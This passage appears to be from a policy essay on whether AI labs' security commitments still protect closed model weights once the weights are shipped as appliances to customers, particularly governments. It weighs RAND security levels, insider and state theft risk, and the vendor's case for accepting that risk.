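A commitment to protect a model against specific attackers can cover less when the model moves to a customer's site. Suppose a lab promises to protect a model against criminals and insiders, but not against the most capable states. In the lab's own data center, that promise covers nearly everyone who can get near the machines. But if the lab installs the model in a ministry of one of those states, the promise doesn't cover the people nearest the machines, so the lab could keep its promise and still lose the model.

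RAND's benchmarks would also restrict deliveries directly. From SL3 up, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights, so a lab would need a separate approval for every appliance. The total number of copies is also fixed in advance. SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights, and SL4 extends this to all third parties. A lab could argue that a customer with a sealed appliance has no access to the weights, but that depends on how well the seal keeps the customer out.

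The draft SL5 standard would rule out most customer sites for the models it covers. Its isolated network is for developing, training and using models inside the lab. It puts all the hardware in rooms built to US standards for handling secret intelligence, where only specially vetted people may go unescorted. A defense ministry may already have such rooms, but it could hardly accept a rule that lets the vendor decide which of the ministry's officers may enter them.

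A vendor that wants its promises to still hold after delivery should state in its policy whether they cover copies on customers' premises and whether the customer counts as an attacker. The second is more awkward to put in writing, particularly if the customer is a government.

### The case for accepting the risk

A vendor still has a good case for shipping a closed model in an imperfect box. Most buyers are banks, hospitals and public agencies that would lose far more from a scandal than they could save in fees. They have auditors, lawyers and employees who might report a theft. The model will probably be out of date before a careful theft is finished, and the vendor's next release gives buyers the best reason to stay on good terms. The Miqu leak also did Mistral little visible harm.

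States are the exception, but the vendor can argue that its own data centers are vulnerable to them too. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible with the security then available, and estimated that the most capable states had more than an 80 percent chance of successfully bribing or persuading an employee. If such a state can already take the weights from the vendor, refusing to sell it an appliance may do little to protect them, and the vendor would lose a customer.

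This is persuasive for a few of the strongest states but much less so for the rest. A middling intelligence service might fail to steal the model from the vendor's headquarters but succeed with a rack in its own capital, where it has unlimited time and no risk of arrest. Each delivery to another country also adds another possible thief, and a single theft is enough to lose the model. If ten independent sites each had a 5 percent chance of a theft, the chance of at least one would be about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

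The argument works best when the buyer is a company and the model could do only limited harm, whoever had it. In that case, an ordinary server with confidential computing, a strict contract and a fingerprinted copy of the model are probably adequate. When a frontier model runs in a state's own building, reputation and law offer little protection, so the vendor should ship only a model it could accept being copied.
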